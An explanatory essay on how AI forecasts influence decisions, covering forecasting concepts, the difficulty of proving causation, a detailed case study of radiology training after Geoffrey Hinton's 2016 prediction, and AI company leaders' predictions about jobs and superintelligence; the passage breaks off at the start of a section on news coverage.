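# How AI forecasts influence career choices, funding and public debate

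## What counts as a forecast changing a decision

AI forecasts are predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect work and society. AI researchers, professional forecasters, bloggers and the heads of AI companies publish them. People often credit these forecasts with large effects, such as students switching degrees, investors spending heavily on data centres, and graduates taking up AI safety work (research, policy and support work meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI). Some of these effects are probably real, but it is hard to show that a given forecast caused one of them.

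The meteorologist Allan Murphy held that forecasts have value only when they influence their users' decisions. Palmer and Richardson (2014) quote him in *Decisions, decisions…!* and then mention a commuter wondering whether to take an umbrella. That case is easy to judge because the commuter knows what she would have done without the forecast, and by evening everyone knows whether it rained. A nineteen-year-old who chooses a degree in light of a forecast for 2035 doesn't know what she would have chosen without it, and won't find out for years whether it was right.

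### Dates, probabilities and stories

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, either as a single date or as probabilities over dates. A *capability forecast* predicts what AI will be able to do by a stated date, such as its score on a test or the longest task it can finish.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, contains both a capability forecast and a timeline for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert on its panel expected that by the end of 2026 an AI would manage software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding 80% of the time. AI nearly reached that level before the survey closed. On May 8 the research group METR, which runs the test, measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The same experts' median forecast for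 AGI was 2050, so unless AGI comes early, nobody will be able to check that forecast for decades.

AGI loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Forecasters define it more precisely in different ways, and their dates vary with the definition. The Institute's version requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

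A forecast can be about when an AI ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, or when it measurably affects the economy. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Someone choosing a career may well find the economist's date more useful.

Survey researchers poll large numbers of AI specialists and report the spread of answers. Forecasting groups pool the judgments of practised forecasters, or build models from trends such as computing power. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median date for AGI was about 2070 in 2020. By early 2026 it was about 2033, though Sarma and colleagues consider the site's criteria easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Company leaders tend to give a date and little else. Dario Amodei, who runs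 Anthropic, said at Davos that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasted his remark with the slower expectations of surveyed experts. Such leaders have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also gain when customers and investors believe them.

A *scenario* is a detailed story of one possible future. The best known, AI 2027, came out in April 2025 from a small group called the AI Futures Project, and in it AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within about a year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the aim was the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written. For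 instance, the team had to pick specific goals for its fictional AI, and Lifland recalls giving that choice perhaps a 10% or 20% probability. On the big points, including timing, they did try to write down roughly what they thought most likely. A scenario is not by itself a claim that the future it describes is likely, but its writers may also be making that claim, so a reader has to find out which parts they consider likely.

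Unlike a bare date, a probability shows how sure the forecaster is, but the wording of the question still matters. The Institute's date of 2050 is conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. This is approximate, since medians of two separate answers don't strictly multiply.

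### The most likely year and the even-odds year

The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster gives even odds that the thing will have happened. The *modal date* is the single most likely one. People mix them up constantly, and the gap can be several years. Here is an invented forecaster's distribution for the arrival of AGI:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives then | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
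|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 75% |
| 2036–2050 | 15% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

2027 is the mode because it has the highest probability of any single year, 20%. The cumulative probability passes 50% during 2030, so 2030 is the median. This person can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive and also that AGI will probably not have arrived by the end of 2029. The mode is earlier than the median because the distribution starts at the present and has a tail that extends for decades.

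By the time AI 2027 was published, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median to 2028, but the title kept his mode, which was still 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blog post that launched the scenario, gave both dates and added that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. When the group published a new model in December 2025, journalists at The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared the old mode with a median-based date from the new model, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's dates had moved later, but part of the delay that newspaper readers saw came from comparing two different measures.

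### Five steps of influence

A forecast affects the world in five steps. Someone comes across it (exposure), comes to think it is about right (belief), decides to act on it (intention), does so (action), and things turn out differently as a result (outcome). Careless claims about influential forecasts often treat evidence for an early step as evidence for a late one.

| Step | Evidence that reaches it | What it leaves open |
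|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Page views, audience figures | Whether readers understood or cared |
| Belief | Opinion surveys | Where the belief came from |
| Intention | Stated plans | Whether people carry them out |
| Action | Enrolment, hiring and spending records | Why people acted |
| Outcome | Earnings, shortages, results of funded work | Which of many causes mattered |

Researchers who study disaster warnings use a similar chain but divide its opening into more steps. In the model that *User Compliance With the Health Emergency and Disaster Management System* describes, exposure means that people received the message, attention means that they cared about it, and comprehension means that they understood it. The distinction is useful for AI forecasts too. The readership of AI 2027 measures exposure, so it counts someone who read the footnotes and someone who came away believing that its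 authors were sure about 2027 equally.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 Swedish adults in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* About 41% expected AI to cause a major rise in unemployment, and 28% expected that computers or robots would someday do every job as well as humans. The researchers suggest that such expectations can influence education and investment choices. That seems plausible, but their analysis doesn't test it or trace the beliefs to any forecast.

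People close to AI can also overestimate how much everyone else is thinking about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions from 421 people, many of whom followed an AI newsletter. They did well on some capability forecasts. For example, their median guess for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But they guessed that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

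The step from intention to action has the best evidence, though most of it comes from outside AI. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews decades of psychological research and concludes that people carry out their intentions about half the time. In experiments that produced a medium-to-large change in people's intentions, behaviour changed by a small-to-medium amount. Many of these studies concern things like exercise, diet and medication, and the review finds that people are more likely to carry out an intention when the act is easy. Retraining for a new career is hard, so students who tell a pollster that they plan to switch fields probably do so less than half the time.

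A forecast can change a person's decision even if that person doesn't believe it. An investor may buy shares in a chip maker, for example, because he expects other investors to believe the forecasts.

### Whether they would have done it anyway

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if nobody had made or heard the forecast. We can't observe this for any one person. If a woman heard a forecast and left accounting, there is no record of what she would have done if she hadn't heard it.

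Asking people whether a forecast changed their decision can overstate its influence. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) collected nearly 200 questions from American polls of 2017 and 2018 that asked people how something had changed their opinion. In one of them, 29% of Alabama voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a candidate for the Senate, made them more likely to support him. Most presumably meant that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, in which people answer a question about how their opinion changed by stating the opinion they hold. When the researchers let some respondents state their opinion first, the exaggeration shrank substantially. Similarly, a student who already disliked accounting could easily answer yes to a poll that asks whether AI has made her rethink her major.

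Graham and Coppock suggest instead asking people both what they think now and what they would have thought without the information. The answers to these paired questions came closer to the results of randomised experiments. The older format gets the direction of an effect wrong far more often, and the small corrections later listed in *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* do not change that result. But people still have to guess what they would have thought, and they sometimes guess wrong.

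When a decision seems to follow from an AI forecast, there are strong rival explanations. A student who gives up on programming may have watched a chatbot do her homework, seen last year's graduates fail to find work in a weak job market, or followed her friends. The forecast and the decision may also have a common cause. After an impressive new model comes out, forecasters may shorten their timelines within days and students may change their plans the same month, without either group influencing the other. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) raises this difficulty for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Separating the effect of the published odds from that of the surrounding news takes something like a natural experiment, in which an event moves the odds without changing the underlying facts.

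Three checks help.

1. Did the change follow the forecast? If enrolment in a subject had been falling for two years already, the forecast didn't start the fall, though it may have steepened it. Timing needs care because forecasts move too. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his date for an earlier milestone, AI that could replace a company's software engineers, had come forward by more than a year. It matters which version a person heard.

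2. Did people who heard the forecast change more than people who did not? Say that 10% of the students who heard one switched degrees, and 8% of those who hadn't. The forecast then accounts for perhaps two points, not ten. Even the two may reflect who was listening, because people who seek out AI forecasts often have strong views already: half of Epoch AI's 421 expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. An *information experiment* deals with this by showing the forecast to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who did not see it.

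3. Does another cause explain the change as well? A forecast can be one cause among several. It can also bring forward a change that would have come a year or two later, which is a real effect but a smaller one than people usually claim.

### Forecasts that alter their own outcome

At the last step, outcome, a forecast can affect whether it comes true. If a traffic service predicts that a bridge will be quiet this morning, drivers may head for it and cause a jam. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic as its example of a self-negating, or self-defeating, prediction. The opposite is a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the sociologist Robert K. Merton defined as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false idea come true (quoted in *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance*, 2024).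 Because the definition requires the original idea to be false, a forecast that would have come true anyway is not self-fulfilling.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this feedback made economic forecasting impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can allow for its own effect. Suppose the service announces that a share *p* of drivers will take the bridge, and the share who then take it is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If it announces 20%, 68% take the bridge, and if it announces 80%, only 32% do, but if it announces 50%, exactly 50% do. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists as long as the response is continuous, meaning that a slightly different announcement never makes the public's behaviour jump. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will respond.

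A small change in a forecast can sometimes change behaviour abruptly. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a simplified Covid-19 case in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few infections and a low one to many, so any single forecast is wrong. Publishing two forecasts, many infections without distancing and few with it, avoids the problem because both stay true whatever the officials choose.

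Forecasts about AI and work could either undermine or fulfil themselves. If students believe that an occupation is finished and stay away, employers run short of people, which undermines the prediction. If employers believe it and stop training beginners, the occupation may shrink much as predicted even when AI can't do the job. Whether a forecast came true therefore doesn't show how many decisions it changed, if any. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasters to tie their numbers to choices, as in the Covid example, because knowing only that an event has a 20% chance gives an official very little idea whether anything she does would change that chance.

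## Radiology after Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, told a conference audience, "People should stop training radiologists now." People have blamed the remark for putting medical students off the specialty, and sometimes for today's shortage of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and didn't object, and that he found the argument compelling.

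### The prediction and the advice

Hinton predicted that software would take over the diagnostic reading of images, and he drew advice from that prediction. Gans argues that we should judge the prediction and the advice separately. Bin Dahmash, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, quote Hinton as saying it is "just completely obvious deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". (Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on examples, in this case labelled scans.) In the video of the talk, he says this will take five years, or possibly ten.

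Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists follows from his prediction only if reading images is most of the job, regulators and hospitals let software do it alone, and doctors don't order many more scans once reading them gets cheaper. Gans objects that Hinton was an expert on the prediction but not on these other matters. The advice also concerned a much longer period than the prediction. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so closing the programmes in 2017 would have cut the supply of new radiologists from 2022 onwards, and each of those lost would have worked for some thirty years.

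Hinton's prediction was more accurate than people remember. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a 2025 Works in Progress essay by the researcher Deena Mousa, opens with CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Deep learning was therefore ahead on at least one narrow task within about a year of the prediction. As a claim about reading scans in general, however, the prediction had failed by 2021 and still looked wrong in 2025.

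### What medical students told researchers

In March 2018 Bo Gong, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, and his colleagues sent an online questionnaire to students at all 17 Canadian medical schools, and 322 replied. Seventy ranked radiology as their first choice of specialty, and 84 did when asked to rank it as if AI were not a consideration. Ridley, in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*, reported that one-sixth of respondents had dropped radiology as their first choice. That fraction is correct only for the 84 students who would otherwise have put radiology first, because the difference of 14 students is about 4% of everyone who replied.

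Gong's team asked students for both their actual choice and the choice they would have made without AI, which is roughly the paired format that Graham and Coppock recommend. But this comparison removes AI altogether, so it can't isolate the effect of forecasts about AI. A student could have ranked radiology lower after watching a program find a lung nodule, or after hearing a forecast from Hinton or Andrew Ng, another well-known AI researcher, who told The Economist that AI would replace radiologists sooner than their executive assistants.

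Bin Dahmash and colleagues used Gong's questionnaire at three medical schools in Riyadh in April 2019. Of the roughly 1,200 students they reached, 476 answered. Radiology was among the top three choices of 125 students, and 139 said it would be if AI were not a consideration. The net difference of 14 comes from 32 students who would have added radiology to their top three if they had set AI aside and 18 who would have removed it. Some of the 18 may like working with new technology, and others may have answered carelessly.

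The Riyadh researchers concluded that the rise from 125 to 139 was not statistically significant, but their test treated the two rankings as if they came from different people. If AI pushed as many students towards radiology as away from it, a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 would occur by chance about 6 or 7% of the time, so the result is borderline. When the students named the people whose opinions on AI in radiology they had heard, they mentioned radiologists most often (41 times), followed by other medical students (31), so whatever Hinton had said probably reached most of them second-hand.

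*Impact of artificial intelligence on the choice of radiology as a specialty* (Brandes, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey emailed to 360 medical students in São Paulo in February 2019, which 101 answered. Of the 26 who had ever considered radiology, 18 no longer did, and 11 of those gave AI as the reason. Those 11 are 42% of the students who had considered radiology, but the sample is small and they were explaining a past decision. The paper adds that up to 70% of medical students change their minds about a specialty before they graduate, so some of the 11 would probably have lost interest anyway. One São Paulo hospital school, the Escola Paulista de Medicina, had a long list of candidates for its 12 radiology places in 2019, as it had in 2015.

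Students who answer such surveys are an unusual group. Among Gong's respondents, 22% ranked radiology first, whereas Bin Dahmash and colleagues note that only 7% of final-year students in the United States applied for radiology even at its peak in 2009. A questionnaire about AI and radiology probably also attracts students who already worry about the subject. The broadest of these surveys, reported by Auloge, Garnon and colleagues (2020) in *Interventional radiology and artificial intelligence in radiology*, found the least worry. They surveyed 9,546 students at two French medical schools and one Belgian one and received 1,459 replies. About 35% called AI a threat to radiologists, and 91% thought radiology had a future. Auloge and colleagues do suspect that talk of AI hurt recruitment, because radiology fell from the most attractive specialty in France in 2012 to seventh in 2017, though most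 of that period came before Hinton's prediction.

Later surveys suggest that AI is a minor consideration for most students. In a 2026 Canadian survey of 401 students and residents, 2.5% called AI extremely influential. For *Factors associated with choosing diagnostic radiology as a future specialty*, AbuAttallah, Qrareya and colleagues (2026) surveyed Palestinian medical students between November 2025 and February 2026. Of 300 students, 102 were considering radiology. Those who had no early radiology teaching, or had never taken part in radiology research, were much less likely to be considering it. The researchers recruited students through WhatsApp, Telegram and Facebook groups, so this sample isn't representative either.

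Information experiments on AI and work have shown forecasts to randomly chosen students, but none of these researchers did so. At best, the surveys show that in 2018 and 2019 a minority of students interested in radiology intended to avoid it because of AI.

### Applications and training places in the United States

American records make it possible to check what students did. Each March the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) assigns new doctors to residencies, the hospital posts in which they train for a specialty. Applicants and programmes rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them. Except for 2016, the numbers of places and places filled in the table below come from NRMP's *Results and Data 2021 Main Residency Match* (2021) and *Results and Data 2026 Main Residency Match* (2026). The 2016 row comes from *Radiology application/match data in past 5 years*, compiled by Cognovi, a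 member of a medical students' forum.

Applicant numbers up to 2021 also come from Cognovi, which got them from the service that handles applications. The later numbers are estimates based on percentages that APDR, the association of American radiology programme directors, gave its members in late 2025.

| Match year | Diagnostic radiology places | Filled | Share filled | Share filled by US MD students | Applicants |
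|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,168 | 1,114 | 95.4% | 64.6% | 1,644 |
| 2017 | 1,090 | 1,068 | 98.0% | 67.9% | 1,892 |
| 2018 | 1,099 | 1,089 | 99.1% | 69.2% | 1,978 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 1,099 | 98.4% | 66.1% | 1,841 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 1,111 | 96.9% | 62.0% | 1,788 |
| 2021 | 1,139 | 1,120 | 98.3% | 65.1% | 1,888 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1,154 | 99.9% | 68.1% | about 2,200 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 1,176 | 100% | 70.1% | about 2,400 |
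| 2024 | 1,186 | 1,182 | 99.7% | 67.1% | about 2,300 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 1,216 | 98.4% | 65.4% | about 2,150 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 1,238 | 97.6% | 65.1% | about 2,050 |

"US MD students" are final-year students at the main type of American medical school. Osteopathic graduates, earlier graduates and doctors from abroad take most of the other places. The drop in places from 2016 to 2017 is probably mostly relabelling, because in 2017 NRMP listed 125 places separately under interventional radiology, in which doctors treat patients using image-guided instruments.

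Students in the 2017 match had already applied when Hinton spoke, so 2018 was the first year in which his prediction could have had much effect. Applications rose that year. Over the next two years they fell by about 10%, and the number of applicants who preferred radiology to any other specialty fell from 1,289 to 1,119. A fall of that size is consistent with the Canadian and Saudi surveys from the same period, but also with ordinary fluctuation. Applications then recovered, and in 2023 radiology had more applicants than in any other year in the table and filled every place.

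Radiology had been through a much worse slump before Hinton's 2016 prediction. Applicants fell from 1,543 in 2009 to 1,141 in 2015, according to match figures in *Supply Demand in Radiology*, and the share of places that went to US graduates fell from 87% to 56%. That count of applicants differs from the one in the table, but the direction is clear. Diagnostic Imaging's *Students Need More Exposure to Radiology* (2015) reported 64 programmes with unfilled places that year. A student writing in Diagnostic Imaging's *May Match Be Ever Your Favor* blamed the job market, because the recession had made radiology posts scarce, and estimated that students' interest follows the job market about two years behind. Heller, in *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?*, found that places rose fairly steadily from 1991 to 2013, while the number of applicants from American schools varied a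 great deal.

By 2018, when Gong's team was collecting its answers, AuntMinnie's *New data from Match 2018 underscore radiology's rebound* (2018) was reporting the specialty's recovery. If Hinton discouraged some students, he did so while a better job market was bringing others back. The match figures show only the combined effect, so the 2018 peak might have been higher without him.

The fall in radiology applications since 2023, which APDR puts at 15.5%, is harder to dismiss because the total number of people applying for American residencies in any specialty fell by only about 2%. Visa problems can't explain most of it. According to RT Medical's *Match Day Radiology 2026* (2026), NRMP noted that changes in immigration policy had made visa sponsorship a bigger consideration in recruitment, but radiology applications are down 12.5% from foreign-trained doctors and 18.9% from US MD students.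 The timing fits students' worry about AI, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave them a far more vivid reason for it than a remark from 2016. It also fits a retreat from an unusually high peak, since there were still more applicants in 2026 than in any year from 2016 to 2021. In the latest year, radiology lost 3.8% of its applicants, while residency programmes overall lost about 6%.

### Whether the prediction caused the shortage

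Mousa reports that vacancy rates for radiologists are at all-time highs. Hinton's prediction did not cause this by frightening students away, because very few training places went unfilled. From 2017 to 2026, American programmes offered 11,612 places in diagnostic radiology and filled all but 159 (1.4%) in the main match. The final shortfall was smaller, because unmatched applicants can take leftover places a few days later. When 2,400 people compete for fewer than 1,200 places, several hundred can drop out without reducing the number of radiologists trained.

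The timing also doesn't fit the claim that Hinton's prediction caused a shortage of radiologists. Students who matched in 2018 finished their residencies in about 2023, so anyone the prediction deterred could only be missing from the workforce since then. The four classes that finished between 2023 and 2026 had 82 unfilled places in total.

Since 1997, federal law has limited the number of residents each hospital can train with money from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Hospitals have paid to train more residents themselves, but the limit has held down the number of new radiologists far more than student preferences have.

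The forecast could still have had effects that the fill rate doesn't measure. For example, hospital managers who believed Hinton might have put off expanding their programmes. The match offered 1,177 radiology places in 2017 and 1,297 in 2022, counting diagnostic and interventional radiology together and excluding the few places reserved for doctors with earlier training. That was a rise of 10%, while places in all specialties rose by 24%. From 2022 to 2026, radiology places grew by 14%, against 13% overall, to reach the 1,478 that Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported.

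The slow years are those in which a forecast of five to ten years would have concerned managers most. But there are other explanations: osteopathic programmes were joining the same match in those years, which inflated the overall total, and radiology departments had just come through a period when their graduates couldn't find jobs. Without records of why hospitals chose the numbers they did, the forecast's effect on those numbers remains a possibility. It would be larger than any effect on students.

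The prediction could also have driven away the strongest students, leaving programmes to fill their places with weaker ones. The earlier slump is a rough test of this. *New 2014 NRMP Charting Outcomes* (UCLA2014, 2014), another forum compilation, shows that the number of US seniors who matched in radiology fell 13%, from 883 in 2011 to 768 in 2014, while the mean score on Step 1, the first national licensing exam, went from 240 to 241. The smaller dip after 2018 therefore probably did little harm. American students also filled a larger share of radiology places in 2023 than in 2016.

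Students may also have shifted towards interventional radiology, which is hands-on and so harder to automate than reading scans. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) reported 496 applicants for interventional residencies, 48% more than in 2020. But the specialty's growth could explain the rise just as well.

Discouraging a few students matters more in countries with fewer radiologists or fewer spare applicants. Brazil has 6.7 radiologists per 100,000 people and Britain has 7.5, against an average of 12.9 in the European Union, according to Brandes and colleagues. American fill rates don't show how much discouragement has mattered in such countries, and the survey evidence from them is too limited to settle the question.

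The forecast may have had a large effect on individuals even where the total didn't change. One of Gong's 14 students, for example, may have become a cardiologist while somebody else took the radiology place. In the terms of the five steps, the forecast would then have changed an action but not the national outcome. The switch may also have reduced the student's income, since by 2025 radiology was the second-highest-paid specialty in the United States, at an average of $520,000 a year.

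### Why hospitals wanted more radiologists

That average is 48% higher than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third in the same period, so radiologists' real pay rose by about a tenth. Mousa gives several reasons why AI didn't push pay down.

Most radiology models look for one finding in one kind of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to get help with a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. A model's accuracy can also drop by as much as 20 percentage points on images from hospitals that didn't supply its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

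Radiologists were using image-reading software long before Hinton's prediction. American regulators approved software for reading mammograms in 1998, Medicare began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of mammograms. Researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a smaller trial, readers using the software caught about half of the cancers, compared with 68% for readers without it, apparently because they assumed an image was clean when the software marked nothing. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

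American regulators set much stricter requirements for software that works alone than for software that assists a doctor. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. A hospital that can't insure the software's reports needs a radiologist to sign them.

Mousa also argues that reading images is a minority of the work. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that it took up 36% of their time. A commenter on her essay reasonably objects that the other 64% includes teaching, interventional procedures and meals. AI could probably take over well above a third of the working time of a typical radiologist who mostly reads scans.

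Her last argument is that faster imaging increases demand for it. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT. No radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back in about half the time, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call demand elastic when people respond to something getting cheaper or quicker by buying so much more of it that total spending, or here total work, goes up.

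AI may come to have the same effect, but it can't explain much of the rise in demand so far, because radiologists weren't using it enough. By one 2024 estimate, 48% used any AI in their practice. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had begun trying it out or using it reported a high degree of success. Radiologists' pay rose in spite of AI or independently of it. Mousa is right in her closing line that radiologists have become busier as the machines have improved, but her evidence doesn't show that one caused the other.

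Those figures are from 2024 and 2025, and general-purpose AI has improved a great deal since then. A model that could read any scan and draft the whole report would remove Mousa's first obstacle, the narrowness of the tools, but insurance and regulation would still be obstacles until somebody changed the rules. The clearest sign of what hospitals expected in 2026 is that in March they offered a record number of training places to doctors who will qualify in about 2031.

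### Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Radiology was expected to be easy to automate because the images are digital, the task is largely pattern recognition, and there are clear answers to train on. Some people therefore called radiologists the canary in the coal mine, the first to suffer if AI was going to replace skilled workers. Gans points out that a dead canary may have died of something other than gas, but a live one means the air is fine. Since radiologists are thriving, he thinks we should be more confident that AI won't displace people elsewhere, though he calls the signal imperfect.

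The strength of that argument depends on how likely radiologists were to stop thriving if AI was going to displace skilled workers on a large scale. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of such displacement. If radiologists had only a 5% chance of still thriving in 2025 with displacement coming, and were certain to thrive without it, seeing them thrive should cut her estimate to about 5%. But if licensing rules and insurers shielded radiologists, so that they had a 70% chance of thriving even with displacement coming, her estimate should fall only to about 41%. These numbers are invented, but the second case looks closer to the truth, since much of Mousa's own explanation is about regulators and insurers.

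People who think radiology is a poor guide to other jobs can add that few workers have such protection. The law doesn't require a licensed person to sign off a marketing email or a customer-service reply, and a mistake in one rarely leads to a malpractice suit. There is also no limit on the number of people who can train to write them, whereas the limit on residencies helps keep radiologists scarce and well paid. Mousa herself gives content moderation as a counterexample, since machines now make 94% of these decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. But she thinks many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs will look like radiology, with varied tasks, high stakes and demand that grows as the work gets cheaper.

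For most of the decade after 2016, radiologists competed with hundreds of separate programs that each answered one question, whereas office workers now face general-purpose models that can take on most of the tasks in a job. Hospitals are only beginning to find out what such models can do with a scan. Accountants and programmers who are reassured by radiologists' continued employment are assuming that something other than weak software protects their own jobs too.

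## AI company leaders' predictions about jobs and superintelligence

Hinton's remark was about one occupation, but the heads of the largest AI companies make predictions about nearly all office work, and they sell the systems that would do that work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made the most specific predictions about jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division, have mostly predicted when AI will become more capable than people.

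### Amodei's warning about office jobs

The best-known prediction comes from an interview with Amodei in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 28, 2025). He said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise American unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. People usually repeat these figures as a quotation, but they are the journalists' paraphrase, and the headline phrase "white-collar bloodbath" is also the journalists' wording. In the closest direct quotation, Amodei describes a future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs", which Axios called one very possible scenario.

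The American labour force is about 170 million people, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). At 10%, roughly 10 million more people would be out of work, and at 20%, roughly 27 million more.

Amodei has returned to the subject several times since then, and his wording has changed.

| Date | What he predicted | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
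| May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, with 10–20% unemployment (paraphrase) | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 |
| January 2026 | "AI will disrupt 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs over 1–5 years" | Early 2027 to early 2031 |
| May 2026 | "If you automate 90% of the job, then everyone does the 10%" | None given |
| June 2026 | A "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" | None given |

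The one-to-five-year period starts again each time he repeats the prediction, so the January version ends about eight months later than the original. "Disrupt" is also vaguer than "wipe out", and could describe a junior analyst who keeps her job but does different work. Reporters didn't always keep the distinction. In Fortune's (2026) account of the January prediction, half of these jobs "will be eliminated".

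In May 2026 Amodei was relying on elastic demand to protect jobs, as Mousa does for radiologists, but by June he was less hopeful. He argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI broadly replicates human thinking, and that the usual adjustments may be too slow. Anthropic released a jobs framework with the essay that prepares for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% or an unprecedented level, without choosing among them.

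In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had had no significant effect on the American labour market so far, though hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had softened. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year. Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, the company's chief executive. Both men could still be right, but unemployment would then have to rise to 10% or more in the last three of the five years that Amodei first allowed.

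### Dates for superhuman AI

*Superintelligence* usually means AI far more capable than the best people at nearly everything. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", which he describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a January 2026 essay, reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel prizewinner, appearing in about 2027. He thought AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years away. In his June essay, he wrote that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular gains in ability that come with more computing power, hold for another year or two.

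Altman wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". If that means 2,000 to 5,000 days, it would arrive between early 2030 and mid-2038. In February 2026 he gave a sooner estimate, telling a summit in Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He has been blunt about job losses but has not said when they will happen. Garicano, in *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, quotes him as saying in 2023 that "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". The 2024 essay is much more cheerful, and in it Altman imagines a lamplighter from the past astonished by today's prosperity.

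Hassabis is the most cautious of the four. At Davos in January 2026, he stood by his estimate of a 50% chance that a system with all human cognitive abilities will exist by the end of the decade. His estimate is for AGI rather than superintelligence. Musk posted in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of that year, or in 2027 at the latest, which is one to two years later than he had first predicted.

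Hassabis's 2030 is twenty years earlier than the median expert's 2050 in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, although the two definitions differ.

### News coverage and employers

Even if a prediction didn't cause a later event, quoting it can strengthen an argument that people were already making, or it can add nothing.

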